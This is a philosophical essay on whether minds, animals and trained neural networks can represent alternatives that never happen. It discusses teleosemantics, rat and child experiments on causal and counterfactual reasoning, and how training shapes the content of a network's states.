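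Davidson's argument depends on the premise that having beliefs requires having the concept of a belief. The premise is false if a creature can have a belief and correct it without thinking of it as a belief. For example, someone who puts her foot down for a stair that isn't there recovers her balance before she thinks about what she believed. Davidson could reply that she had only a bodily expectation, not a belief. But then his argument covers only beliefs in a demanding sense, and simpler states might still be about things and be wrong about them.

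Representing that things could have been different is not the same as representing that one's beliefs could be false. A map with two roads to a village shows two ways of getting there without representing anyone's beliefs. Davidson's argument would apply directly only if a system had to think about its own beliefs to compare the two roads.

### What a bee's dance is about

The philosopher Ruth Millikan tries to explain original meaning without assuming a mind. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) begins with what she calls proper functions. The proper function of a type of thing is, roughly, whatever it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. A thing does not have to perform its proper function most of the time. The eyeblink reflex, for example, may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

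A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive. The angle of the dance shows the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and its duration shows the distance. Suppose each second of dancing in one hive corresponds to a kilometre, and a bee dances for two seconds at 40 degrees to the right of vertical. The bees that follow the dance fly two kilometres, keeping 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

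Millikan's theory assigns a content to this dance in four steps:

1. We identify the producer, which is the mechanism that turns the first bee's journey into a dance.
2. We identify the consumer, which is the mechanism in the other bees that turns the dance into a flight. Its function is to get them to nectar.
3. We ask what had to be true when consumers of this kind succeeded in the past because they followed a dance. There had to be nectar at the place that matched the dance.
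4. We apply the same rule to the present dance. It means that there is nectar two kilometres away at 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

If cows have since eaten the flowers that a bee's dance indicates, the dance is wrong whether or not anyone interprets it, and it is about nectar that isn't there. The philosopher Papineau says in *Teleosemantics* that any representation divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would not. A state that can be false can therefore be about a situation that does not occur. If Millikan is right about bees, this requires much less than a human mind.

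Even if no bee has ever danced for exactly two seconds at exactly 40 degrees, the rule covers that dance, because it covers every angle and length. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, says that a new item can have a "derived" function, which it gets from the device that produced it. ("Derived" has a different sense here than in "derived meaning", since nobody interprets the item.) If a chameleon changes colour to match its surroundings, its new pattern can have the function of hiding it even if no chameleon has ever had that pattern before. Millikan extends the idea to a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards.

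Theories that require each kind of desire to have its own history of success have more trouble explaining new desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree by starlight, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted this, so on such a theory the first person to want it would have a desire with no particular content.

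### An option that nobody takes

A mistaken dance still sends bees out as if the nectar were there. The woman who thinks of a wet walk, however, does not believe that she is taking one. A system that considers an alternative must keep it separate from what it treats as fact. Millikan reports neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's suggestion that we imagine a movement using some of the brain areas that produce it, while inhibiting the usual connections to the muscles.

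It is also harder to find the success that gives a thought its content when the thought is about a situation that never occurs. In one of Millikan's examples, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone keep off the rain in the normal way only if the umbrella is there. But a woman's thought of a wet walk succeeds when she avoids the walk, so the walk's taking place can't explain the thought's success.

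Millikan writes that the representation of a possible action serves its function "only if and when it is acted upon". This makes sense for an animal that sees a gap in a hedge as a way through, but it does not fit the chess program's score of minus 3 for the capture, which serves its function when the program rejects that move.

Her theory can cover this case if we treat the part of the program that compares moves as the consumer, whose function is to pick the better move. The scores can reliably lead it to good moves only if they match the consequences of both the moves it rejects and the move it makes. Here, it must be true that the program would have lost a bishop if it had made the capture.

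That condition is itself a counterfactual, but actual facts determine what would have followed the capture. These are the positions of the pieces, the rules of chess and how the opponent plays. They can explain why it was good to reject the capture, even though the loss never happened, just as a bird's eyesight explains why a dark shell would have saved a pale beetle.

However, the program's success in choosing moves does not give its scores very precise content. The program scored the retreat at plus 0.5 and the capture at minus 3. If it had scored the capture at minus 30, it would still have retreated, and the game would have had the same result. Any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves every choice between moves unchanged. So a history of good choices may establish that minus 3 means "worse than the retreat", but not how much worse.

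The size of the score matters if the program also has to gamble. Suppose it can do nothing, which is worth 0, or take a 20 per cent chance of losing 3 points for an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1. The gamble is worth

(0.2 × −3) + (0.8 × 1) = −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2,

so the program should take it. If it overrated the loss at 30 points, it would calculate

(0.2 × −30) + (0.8 × 1) = −6 + 0.8 = −5.2

and wrongly refuse. The more ways a system uses its estimates of what would happen, the more exactly its successes can fix what those estimates are about.

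### A route on an inner map

Shea's theory does not need a separate consumer. It starts from what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces in a range of circumstances and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. An internal state has content when its relation to the world helps explain how the system produces such an outcome. The relation may be a correlation, as when some cells are more active the more objects there are in a bucket, or a correspondence between structures, as with a map.

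Suppose an animal has four groups of brain cells, one each for its nest, a pond, a rock and a bush with berries. One group can set off another after a delay proportional to the walking time between the two places.

| Part of the route | Walking time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nest to pond | 2 |
| Pond to bush | 3 |
| Nest to rock | 4 |
| Rock to bush | 4 |

While the animal sits in its nest, its brain runs through two routes to the bush, one by the pond and one by the rock. The pond sequence corresponds to a 5-minute walk and the rock sequence to an 8-minute walk, so the animal goes by the pond. It has never walked from the nest to the bush by way of the rock.

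The rejected sequence can still be about the rock route. The animal has walked from the nest to the rock for other reasons, and from the rock to the bush when it happened to be at the rock. The same delays helped it choose well on those trips, so the parts of the sequence have a history of success, though the whole sequence does not.

If the animal had never walked from the rock to the bush, the last delay would need another source of content. It could have one if the brain sets these delays by a general method, such as judging distances by eye, that has worked for other pairs of places. If the delay were an accident, nothing in Shea's theory would make it right or wrong about the walk, which seems correct.

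The animal also has to use the correspondence. The four delays might happen to match the differences in price between four cheeses, but that match wouldn't explain how the animal finds berries.

Shea does not think every causal process involves content. Describing the movement of a rifle's firing pin as a message that a finger has pulled the trigger would only relabel the steps of the causal chain. He also excludes some bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to swim towards oxygen-free water, because they do not reach it in varied ways and even dead ones line up with a magnetic field. A rat, by contrast, can reach food from many starting points by many routes, and explaining its behaviour in terms of places captures a pattern that a list of its limb movements would miss.

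Shea sets aside conscious states and ordinary beliefs and desires, so he does not claim to explain the woman's deliberate thought about rain. Artiga (2026) argues that it is unclear whether structural representation, on any interpretation, can play the theoretical role that recent philosophers have given it.

### Functions from learning

Human brains did not evolve to represent umbrellas. For teleosemantics to explain thoughts about umbrellas, learning must be able to create functions, as evolution does, or at least pass on the functions of the learning mechanisms.

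The philosopher Justin Garson argued in 2011 that selection does not require copying. Suppose a young animal starts with ten connections between two groups of brain cells. Experience weakens seven of them, while the three that help the animal predict where food will be survive. These three have not reproduced, but they have lasted longer than the others because of what they did, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a form of selection that could be a basis for representational content.

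This may seem too generous, since hard rocks on a beach also last longer than soft ones, and nobody thinks hardness has the function of resisting waves. Garson later restricted the idea to populations whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Connections in the brain can compete in this way, whereas one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's.

Shea avoids the problem by treating learning from feedback as a separate way of stabilising an outcome, whether or not it counts as selection. This suits artificial networks, because training usually works by repeatedly adjusting the numbers in a single network instead of choosing among many networks. On either account, a state needs more than a function to have content, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but is not about anything.

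### Words as lists of numbers

In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced Word2Vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by training on a large body of text. In one version, training adjusts the numbers to distinguish word pairs that occur near each other in the text from pairs drawn at random.

Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that "umbrella" has the embedding (1, 2). Each possible neighbour has a list of its own, say (0.5, 0.75) for "rain" and (−1, 0) for "piano". We multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

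umbrella and rain: (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.75) = 2  
umbrella and piano: (1 × −1) + (2 × 0) = −1

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns these totals into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.27 that the pair is real. If "umbrella" and "rain" occur together in the text, training changes the numbers slightly to raise the first probability.

Fintan Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to an algorithm of this kind and concludes that the embeddings represent the contexts in which words appear. On this account, the embedding of "umbrella" is about the contexts of that word, not about umbrellas. Mallory also argues that changes to an embedding correspond to changes in what it represents, much as a change in the angle of a bee's dance corresponds to a change in direction. The embeddings even give a probability for pairs of words that never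 occurred together in the text, just as the dance can point to a place where no bee has been.

Mallory classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe how things are and direct what to do. A bee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and directs other bees there. Millikan contrasts such states with beliefs, which only describe, and desires, which only direct.

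Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if we add to the core of teleosemantics the claim that simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then all representations are. Calling embeddings pushmi-pullyu would then not distinguish them from beliefs. This is especially awkward for counterfactuals, because a system that considers an option it will reject needs a state that describes the option without directing the system to take it.

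### Whose purposes?

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further than Mallory and argue that some states of language models are about the world beyond text. For a state to be about something, they require that it carry information about that thing and that evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. The information can reach a model indirectly, through what people have written, just as most of us know about quarks only from books and teachers. The selection can come from the further training that developers give chatbots to make their answers accurate, since accuracy depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that training on text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a model has to predict legal moves in a board game.

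They also take seriously the possibility that such states have contents that match no human concept. If so, a network that correctly predicts that somebody would have got wet might be tracking features of the situation that we have no words for.

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their argument, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that the meaning still comes from the people who write the text, set the targets and interpret the outputs. He says that a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature, but the thermometer understands nothing. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how training a network differs from tuning an industrial controller, since people judge what counts as success in both cases.

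Mann and Pain reply to a similar objection by the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. They agree that correlation alone does not amount to content, but argue that teleosemantics relies instead on a correspondence that a function picks out, which makes it possible for a state to be wrong. This answers the point about correlation, but not Kryszak's question. Shea can accept that some controllers have states with content, because he thinks designed control mechanisms often have the features his theory requires.

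*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) objects instead that Coelho Mollo and Millière only add another description of grounding to the existing ones, and that descriptions are not the grounding itself. This is true but does little to weaken their account, since a description of digestion can be correct without digesting anything, and the same holds for a description of grounding.

The conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) accepts that states of artificial networks can have content, but proposes that this content comes from what people design, deploy or use the system to do, not from training. On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word. A part of the chatbot then has the function of doing whatever it does to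 help answer them.

A part can have a function even if nobody knows what it does. Ancient Roman concrete lasted in seawater because its minerals formed tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but according to the abstract, the minerals had the function of forming them, because this made the concrete last as the Romans intended.

If this proposal is right, a network's states can be about things that no person has noticed, but only because people have purposes for the network. One argument for it is that researchers who study networks usually want to explain how well a system does its current job. That gives them a good reason to describe the system's parts in terms of that job, but a weaker reason to think that those parts represented nothing before anyone found a use for them.

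### A stranger at the front door

In 1987, Davidson imagined an accidental collision of particles in a swamp creating an exact physical copy of him. Suppose that the accident instead copies the woman at her front door, umbrella in hand. The copy looks at the sky and says that she would get wet without the umbrella.

Searle should allow that the copy means what she says, because her brain has the same causal powers as the original's. If her brain also gives her the same experiences, the phenomenal intentionality theory implies that she is thinking about a wet walk. On Millikan's theory she is not thinking about anything, because none of her states has a history. Davidson thought a copy of himself would have no thoughts either, since it would never have learned its words by dealing with the things they stand for. On Shea's theory, her states could acquire content once she starts learning from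 what happens to her.

Many people find it absurd to deny that the copy has thoughts. Millikan and others reply that a theory of what meaning really is does not have to fit our reactions to imaginary cases. They compare the copy's thoughts to XYZ, the liquid in Putnam's story that passes for water but isn't.

The philosopher Fred Dretske imagined a junkyard storm that by chance produces a replica of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" never moves. Dretske thought that calling the gauge broken, though tempting, would be a mistake, because nobody had designed it to measure fuel. He suggested that our reaction to the swamp copy may be mistaken in the same way. The analogy is less convincing if the copy has experiences, since it then apparently seems to her that rain is coming.

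*Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers a version of the theory in which the copy's thoughts have meaning because they are well explained as optimised to match the world, whatever their actual history. This version fits most people's reactions better, but it gives up the history that Millikan uses to explain how a state can be wrong.

All these philosophers can agree that the copy would stay dry, compare two routes to work, and explain why she had rejected one. Searle's argument also didn't depend on the man in the room giving wrong answers. Some abilities matter to some of the theories, such as language to Davidson's and flexible success to Shea's. But once two systems have the same abilities, further tests of what they can do will not reveal which has original meaning. We can still test whether a chess program correctly works out what would follow from a move it rejects.

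## Do animals and young children represent alternatives to what happens?

An adult who says that she would have got wet is plainly considering something that didn't happen. Rats and apes cannot tell us what they are considering, and toddlers can tell us only a little, so experimenters must infer this from behaviour or brain cell activity. Studying these animals and children can help show how much of a mind is needed to represent an alternative. If Davidson was right that thought requires language, rats and apes have no thoughts about alternatives.

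Alternatives can lie in the future or in the past. A dog that runs between the front and back doors because its owner may come through either is preparing for two possible futures, both still open when it acts. Suppose the owner then comes in at the back while the dog is at the front. If the dog realised it would have met her sooner at the back door, it would be representing a past counterfactual, which requires considering something it knows did not happen. An animal might well prepare for two possible futures without ever representing a past counterfactual.

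### Hearing a tone and making one

A barometer needle that moves to "low" by itself is a good sign of a storm, but someone who pushes it there should not expect one. Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, tested whether rats make a similar distinction. In their experiment, a light corresponded to the air pressure, a tone to the needle and sugar water to the storm.

Over six days, each rat had 24 trials in which the tone followed the light, 24 in which sugar water followed the light, and 24 in which sugar water came at the same time as a noise. (For some rats, a clicking sound replaced the light, and the tone and the noise swapped roles.) The experimenters then put a lever into the cage for the first time. In one condition, pressing it sounded the tone. A rat in the next cage heard the tone at the same moments, but its lever did nothing.

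A rat that hears the tone without having caused it can infer that the light came on, and therefore that there should be sugar water, but a rat that made the tone itself has no reason to infer this. The experimenters counted how often the rats put their noses into the feeder.

*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006) reports results from 23 of the 32 rats that started the experiment. The researchers lost four to equipment failures and excluded five that had not learned to expect food after the light. Rats that had produced the tone visited the feeder less than rats that only heard it. There was no detectable difference of this kind for the noise, which had been paired directly with food. The contrast between the tone and the noise was only just significant (P = 0.05), meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in twenty.

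In another experiment, with 40 rats, some learned that the tone came before the light and the light before the food, while others learned that the light came before both the tone and the food. For the first group, making the tone by pressing a lever should be as good a sign of food as hearing it. The results fitted this prediction between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, when only the second group looked for food less after making the tone themselves. During the tone, however, lever-pressing rats visited the feeder less, with no clear difference between the two kinds of training.

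Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that rats make causal inferences that current associative theories cannot explain. Associative theories explain behaviour by learned links between events, without assuming that the animal represents one event as causing another.

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, offered a simpler explanation: a rat busy with the lever is less likely to visit the feeder. Blaisdell's team had anticipated this, pointing out that rats visited the feeder often after producing the noise with the same lever, and that rats that made the tone and rats that heard it pressed about equally often (averages of 21 and 19). But these averages do not show whether the rats were pressing while the tone was on. When Dwyer's team repeated the experiments and recorded this, they found fewer visits to the feeder in the conditions with more pressing.

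Their evidence has a gap too. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, concede that the repeat experiment did not reproduce the crucial result, in which producing the sound mattered after one kind of training but not after another. They also accept that competition between lever and feeder does not rule out causal reasoning. Someone turning on a sprinkler at the front of the house can't also be taking in washing at the back, but she may still know that the sprinkler, not rain, is wetting the windows. Dwyer and Burgess prefer the simpler explanation because of C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour.

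*Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats* (Burgess, Dwyer and Honey, 2012) reports stronger evidence against causal reasoning. If rats had a causal model, another possible cause of the sound should make them expect food less only after common-cause training, in which the light caused both the sound and the food. But pressing an unfamiliar lever reduced visits to the feeder whether or not the rats had received this training. Once the rats knew the lever as a possible cause of the sound, pressing it had no effect. In a third experiment, rats with common-cause training responded more to the sound when it followed another cue that had predicted it, which is the opposite of what a causal model implies. The novelty of the lever may therefore explain much of the original result.

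Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, replicated the original difference in 20 rats, but tracked behaviour in two-second steps. The rats nosed the feeder unusually often just before they touched the lever and much less often just afterwards. Rats whose lever did nothing showed a similar drop around when they touched it. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that a hungry rat grabs a lever much as it would grab prey, at the peak of a sequence of feeding behaviour. On this view, the groups differed because the tone reached them at different points in that sequence.

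They also object to the reasoning behind the experiment, because a rat that can see that the light is off should not infer from the tone that the light came on, whoever made the tone. This objection is weaker against the experiment with 40 rats, because the experimenters had removed the bulb before the test. Still, these studies together make it doubtful that the rats reasoned about causes.

There is better evidence that rats can act on what they have learned by observation alone. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward distinguishes three levels of causal understanding. At the lowest, a creature learns only what its own actions cause. At the next, it understands that others' actions can cause the same results. At the highest, it understands that the same relationship can hold in nature when nobody acts. He takes an example from the psychologists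 Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who doubted that an ape that had seen the wind shake fruit from a tree would think to shake the branch. Woodward thought that nonhuman animals rarely act on what they learn by watching.

In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, however, rats that could press a lever to make a harmless sound avoided doing so after experimenters had paired the sound with something unpleasant. They no longer avoided it if the sound had stopped predicting the unpleasant thing, or if that thing was no longer unpleasant. This is a simpler version of what the ape would have to do, but two learned links, from lever to sound and from sound to unpleasantness, would be enough to explain the rats' behavior.

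Even on the most generous interpretation, rats in these experiments only had to predict what would come next. A rat can treat its lever press as the cause of the tone without considering what would have happened if it had not pressed. On Pearl's ladder of causation, predicting the result of an action belongs to intervention, one rung below counterfactuals.

### Both arms of the maze

The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains "place cells", each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular place. Once experimenters know which cell goes with which place, they can tell when a rat's brain activity is typical of a place other than the one the rat is in.

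Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats. The rats ran along a forked path and had to choose the correct arm without any outside signal. As they approached the fork, cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm sometimes fired in alternation, each for about an eighth of a second. Some of this activity therefore corresponded to the arm that the rat did not go on to enter. The team found 141 periods of regular alternation, 93 of which were unlikely to be due to chance. The alternation often happened while the rats were running fast, without the pauses and head turns that usually suggest deliberation.

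These cells can fire as they typically do in an arm the rat is not in, so they are better candidates than a thermometer's mercury for representing an unrealised option. It is less clear that the rat uses them to choose. Single cells showed more of the relevant firing pattern on the way to the fork than on the way back, which suggests a connection with choosing, but the activity did not reliably predict which way the rat would go. We should expect this if the rat was considering both arms, but also if the alternating activity had nothing to do with its decision. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have to change the activity and see whether the choice changed.

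A fairly simple mechanism could produce the alternation. *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession* describes a network of simulated cells that become less active after firing. After activity spreads down one arm of a simulated maze, the cells for that arm become less active, so activity spreads down the other arm next. This involves no deliberation, but a state with a simple cause can still represent something, as long as the animal uses it because of what it stands for.

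*Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* reports that the hippocampus also represents paths an animal might take in an open space, where there is no fork. This activity may therefore be a routine part of moving about.

The hippocampus may even do something similar for the past. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* describes activity corresponding to places behind an animal, on a path it had not just taken, and suggests that this may represent an alternative past. But the same activity could also represent a place the rat might turn round and go to. It would represent a past counterfactual only if something else in the rat treated the path as one it might have come by.

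### The offer a rat passed up

Regret requires a thought about what would have happened otherwise. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, Steiner and Redish (2014) looked for signs of regret in four rats. The rats ran on a circular track, called Restaurant Row, with four feeders that offered banana, cherry, chocolate and unflavoured food. When a rat reached a feeder, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait there, from 1 second up to 30 or 45. The rat could wait or move on. It had only an hour, so waiting for one flavour left less time for the others.

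Each rat had a time limit for each flavour, and usually waited if the delay was shorter than the limit and left if it was longer. Suppose a rat's limit is 15 seconds for both cherry and banana. If it skips cherry when the wait is 5 seconds and then finds that banana will take 25, it has made a mistake by its own standards.

Steiner and Redish compared such cases with two kinds of bad luck. In one, the rat waits 5 seconds for the cherry, eats it and is then offered banana after a 25-second wait. In the other, it rightly skips a 25-second wait for cherry and then gets the same poor offer of banana. Both should disappoint the rat without giving it anything to regret.

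After a mistake, the rats tended to look back towards the feeder they had left. They were also more likely to wait out the long delay, and then they ate quickly. The experimenters recorded cells in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, two regions that help to evaluate outcomes. These cells responded differently to different feeders, and after a mistake their activity represented the action the rat had failed to take. Redish told Medical Xpress, in *Study reveals rats show regret* (2014), that people regret "the thing you didn't do", and that the orbitofrontal activity likewise represented what the rat should have done, not the food it had missed.

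In an earlier paper, *The Road Not Taken*, Steiner and Redish (2012) reported a slightly different result. They recorded rats that had chosen the wrong feeder and found it empty. Orbitofrontal activity then switched to represent the place where there would have been a reward, which Steiner and Redish describe as representing the reward that could have been. So whether the brain activity represents a missed action or a missed reward may depend on the task.

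These results are the best evidence that an animal without language represents a past alternative. The activity occurs just after the rat could have discovered its mistake and concerns the option that would have been better. The comparisons also rule out some simpler explanations. For example, the rat is not just remembering the last feeder, because it had also passed a feeder in the cases of bad luck.

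The evidence doesn't rule out that the rat looks back because it still wants the food it left, without thinking that things would have gone better if it had waited. The rat has just left an attractive offer without eating only in the mistaken cases. A useful comparison would be rats that skip a cherry offer with a 5-second wait and then meet a banana offer with the same wait, because they have also left attractive food behind but have much less to regret.

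The rats' behaviour also doesn't clearly show what they felt. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* describes similar tasks for people. After passing up a good offer and then meeting a poor one, people were less likely to accept the poor offer than in the comparison cases, whereas rats had been more likely to. Both species treated mistakes differently from bad luck, but waiting longer cannot simply be taken as a sign of regret.

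An animal can learn to avoid a sequence of choices because it has ended badly before, without considering how else it might have ended. Such learning therefore does not establish that animals experience regret, although *Mice learn to avoid regret* treats it as a further sign that they do.

### A ball that can fall either way

In 2016, the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf reported a test of whether apes and children prepare for two possible futures. An experimenter drops something desirable into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it may come out of either exit. Anyone who realises this should hold a hand under each.

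*Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) summarises the results of such experiments. Four-year-old children cover both exits on the first trial and keep doing so. Two-year-olds rarely cover both at first, but some learn to after several trials, though a few later go back to covering one. Monkeys and apes do not cover both on the first trial, but some individuals learn to do so fairly consistently. Elephants tested alone performed much like two-year-old children and some of the other primates.

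The first trial matters most because later ones provide practice. If the ball comes out on each side equally often, a child who always covers one exit will catch it about 6 times in 12, while a child who covers both can catch it every time. The extra catches could teach a child to use both hands even if she never thinks about where the ball might go. Failure on the first trial is harder to interpret, since a child or an ape may not have understood the tube, or may be content to catch the ball half the time.

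The psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggest that young children cover only one exit because they simulate one outcome and take it as fact. For example, a child imagines the ball coming out on the left and puts her hand there. If this is right, she can represent an event that may never happen, but she has no way to mark it as merely possible and keep another possibility open alongside it.

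Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that chimpanzees can prepare for more than one outcome. The chimpanzees had two pieces of food to protect and could lose one to a stone falling through a tube. In some trials the tube had an exit above each piece, so either could be lost. In others it had one exit, so only one piece was in danger. The chimpanzees protected both pieces more often when both were in danger.

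The researchers behind the forked tube questioned this interpretation in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024). They argue that a chimpanzee may simply want both pieces, and pay more attention to both when there is an exit above each, without thinking that the stone will hit one or the other. They add that chimpanzees sometimes point to two rewards at once even when they can have only one.

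The same movement can fit two different thoughts. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* (2018) describes a "double tube", two separate tubes side by side, into which an experimenter drops two balls at once. A child has to cover both exits here too, but nothing is uncertain, because a ball will come out of each. The forked tube contains only one ball, so wanting both rewards is no reason to cover both exits. This makes it a better test than Engelmann's of whether an animal understands that only one of two things will happen. The chimpanzees in Engelmann's test may have understood this, but they could have protected their food just as well by treating each piece as in danger.

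### Two pairs of muddy boots

None of these tube tests is about the past. An experimenter generally has to use words to ask a child what would have happened, and psychologists disagree about when children understand the question.

Suppose Anna and Ben both walk across a clean kitchen floor in muddy boots. If Anna had taken her boots off, the floor would still be dirty, because Ben walked across it too. As with Joe's exam score, a child has to change one fact and keep the rest to get this right. A child who says the floor would be clean may be relying on a general rule that people without muddy boots leave floors clean. The psychologist Eva Rafetseder and her colleagues used stories like this to argue that young children who appear to reason counterfactually are often following such rules, and that children continue to make the mistake well into their school years.

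Angela Nyhout and Patricia Ganea think that children can reason counterfactually much earlier. They tested children with a box that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Four- and five-year-olds could say whether the light would still have come on without one of the blocks, even when another block was enough to turn it on. The box has an advantage over stories because children have no familiar rule about blocks lighting up boxes that could mislead them.

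But the box may also make the question easier by letting the child answer it with a prediction. If the blocks are still in front of her, she can ask herself whether the light would stay on if somebody took one away now, and the answer is the same. She cannot do this with the muddy floor, because taking Anna's boots off now would not clean it. So children may be able to hold the other facts fixed by four or five, but need longer to do so when the events are over and their effects remain.

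### Language, possibility or something less

Two-year-olds can talk, but they rarely cover both exits of the forked tube at first, so having some language is not enough for that task. Learning more language might help, particularly words such as "might" and "or". But children change in many other ways between two and four, so the difference in performance between those ages does not show that language is responsible.

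The clearest evidence of reasoning about past counterfactuals comes from children who can answer questions in words. No comparable result shows that an ape, an elephant or a rat imagines the past with one fact changed and the rest kept the same, although the Restaurant Row results in rats come closest. The difference may be partly due to the tests, since it is much easier to ask a child about Ben's boots than to find something an ape would do only if it had considered a similar alternative.

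Apes may also fail for reasons unrelated to representing alternatives. In box-stacking experiments that Woodward discusses, apes put boxes far over the edge of those below, sometimes pulled out a box that was holding up others, and showed little sign of working out what a stack would do before building it. When they needed a tool to push food out of a tube, some used sticks that were too short, or tape, which bends. Woodward suggests that an ape may know weight mainly as the effort of lifting, and so not see how weight affects whether a stack will stand. Such an ape could imagine a stack it has not built but be wrong about whether it would stand.

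Young children do better with some problems of this sort. Woodward describes a device with a switch and two interlocking gears that turn together. Children worked out which gear moved the other from what happened when someone turned the switch off, removed one gear and turned the switch on again. They could do this without having moved the gears themselves. They had to combine the results of removing each gear, which gave them something close to the knowledge a person needs to say what the device would have done.

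Representing an event that does not happen seems to require much less than this. If a toddler imagines the ball coming out on the left and it comes out on the right, she has represented such an event without needing a concept of possibility. A rat whose brain cells briefly represent the maze arm it does not enter may have done the same. The toddler needs more than this to put a hand under each exit before the ball falls, because she has to allow for an outcome that conflicts with the one she has imagined.

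## Do trained systems represent alternatives that nobody programmed them to compare?

An artificial neural network is easier to study than a rat's brain. Experimenters can record only a small fraction of a rat's brain cells, and they have to guess at much of the history that shaped them. With a network, researchers can read every number inside it, change any of them and run it again on the same problem. They also know how it was made, so they can tell whether anyone programmed it to compare options.

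The chess program that scores a capture at minus 3 compares moves because its programmers wrote it to do so. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a description of a board, into an output, such as a move. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

### Learning from a score

Suppose a network plays a puzzle in which it has to push boxes onto marked squares. In one position it can push a box left or right. To keep the arithmetic short, let a single number, w, control this choice, so that the chance of pushing left is 1/(1 + e^−w). At the start w is 0 and the chance is 50 per cent. The network happens to push left, goes on to solve the puzzle and gets a score of 1. A simple training rule multiplies half the score by the chance that the network would have pushed right, and adds the result to w:

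w = 0 + 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

The chance of pushing left in that position is now about 56 per cent. If the network had failed and scored 0, the rule would not have changed w.

The rule uses the probability of the push to the right, but no information about where that push would have led. Only results that occurred change the numbers. In Dennett's terms, this kind of training is Skinnerian.

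A real network uses many of the same numbers in every position, so a change made after one puzzle also affects what it does in new puzzles. Nobody has worked out where each possible push in a new puzzle would lead. Training may have given the network only a large collection of habits, such as pushing a box away from a wall, or it may have produced something Popperian, which tries out pushes internally before making any. Both could earn high scores, so we can't tell from the training rule alone which one the network has learned.

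### The designers' part in it

A sceptic can say that a mind was involved all along, because the puzzle-player's designers decided to score a solved puzzle higher than an unsolved one. On this view, the network only carries out a comparison that the designers wanted, as a calculator does its owner's sums.

But the score only ranks results, such as a box on a marked square above a box stuck in a corner. It doesn't specify which push leads to the corner from the current position, and the designers may not know. Similarly, a shepherd might breed from whichever dogs bring in the most sheep, and years later a descendant might run round a hill instead of over it because it remembers a bog at the top. The shepherd's preferences help to explain why such a dog exists, but the memory of the bog is the dog's own, and the shepherd may never have been up the hill.

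We can also imagine that nobody chose the scoring rule, because a fault wiped the designers' file and a random number generator happened to fill it with the same rule. Training on the same puzzles from the same starting numbers would then produce an identical network. Someone who thinks that a network's states get their meaning from its designers' purposes can still say that the two networks differ in meaning, but they would work the same way and be able to do the same things.

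Designers' minds can also influence a trained system in ways that matter more than the score. People choose the network's general form, which makes some solutions easier to learn than others, and they choose the examples it learns from. A language model learns from text full of people's thoughts about what would have happened if things had been different. When it answers a question of that kind, it may be reproducing a comparison that somebody already made. A network that learns only from its own attempts at a puzzle has no such comparisons to copy, so it provides a cleaner test.

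### What changing conditions reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a precise version of the idea that a network needs some knowledge of how its surroundings work to cope with unfamiliar conditions. If an agent's regret (how far its average result falls short of the best possible) stays low across a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. "Agent" here means only something that pursues outcomes and would act differently if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed.

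The proof rests on several assumptions. The environment consists of variables that affect one another, with no common cause left out. The agent makes a single decision, which does not alter those variables, just as a weather forecast does not alter the weather. No decision is best in every possible environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. The changes are interventions on the variables, or random mixtures of such interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred and must then do well without practice. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable could change without affecting which decision is best.

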